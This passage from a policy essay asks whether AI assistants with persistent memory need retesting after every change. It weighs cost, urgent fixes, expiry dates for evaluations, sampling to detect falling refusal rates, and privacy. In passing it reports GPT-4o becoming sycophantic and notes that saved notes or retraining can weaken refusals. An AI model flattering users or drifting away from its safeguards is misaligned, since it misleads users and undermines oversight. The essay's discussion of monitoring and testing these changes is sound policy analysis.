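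### The case against retesting every change

For an assistant with memory, legislators cannot practically avoid these questions of definition by requiring a new test after any change, because every saved note would count as a change.

Testing takes money and time, even for ordinary updates. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's extra safety monitoring would add 20 per cent to the computing overhead of development and would probably make customers wait longer for new agents. Large developers can absorb such costs more easily than small ones. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the companies that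 would pay for the tests, but it acknowledged that rules could be badly calibrated "in either direction", so they could also be too weak.

The most persuasive objection to mandatory retesting is that it delays urgent repairs. If a company must run tests for two weeks before closing a security hole, its users remain exposed for those two weeks. The company may also put off small repairs and release them together, which leaves each hole open for longer. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed its standing instructions within days and then restored an earlier version. A rule requiring full tests before either step would have kept the sycophantic version in use for longer.

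The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes generally lets manufacturers strengthen a device's cybersecurity without a new application, as long as the repair has no other effect on the device. An engineer can often show this for conventional software by examining the code, but it is much harder to show for a repair made by retraining, since training on harmless data can weaken refusals. A regulator could instead allow an urgent repair immediately and require the tests within, say, two weeks of its release. Restoring a version that has already passed should need no new test, unless the system also has a memory that the old version has never run with.

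For slower changes, setting a deadline for retesting may work better than defining which changes require it. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that an evaluation should state how long its results are expected to hold, and that regulators should move from one-off approval to continuous certification, with a live view of how a system behaves. An expiry date would require the assistant with notes to be retested even if nobody could agree on whether a note is a change.

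Running such a test twice a year need not take much work. Suppose the notes have lowered refusals from 95 to 70 per cent for 2 per cent of users. A random sample of 300 users would include about six of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. Testers could detect a fall that large with reasonable confidence using about 30 prompts per copy, so the first round would need 9,000 prompts. Chance would produce around 15 false alarms, so they would have to test every suspicious copy again with new prompts. Detecting smaller or rarer changes would take much more work.

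Privacy could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each user's copy would raise privacy concerns, and an assistant's notes may describe illnesses, debts or disputes at work. The developer could run the tests automatically on copies held by its own systems and give a regulator only the scores. But finding out why a score fell may require someone to read the notes.
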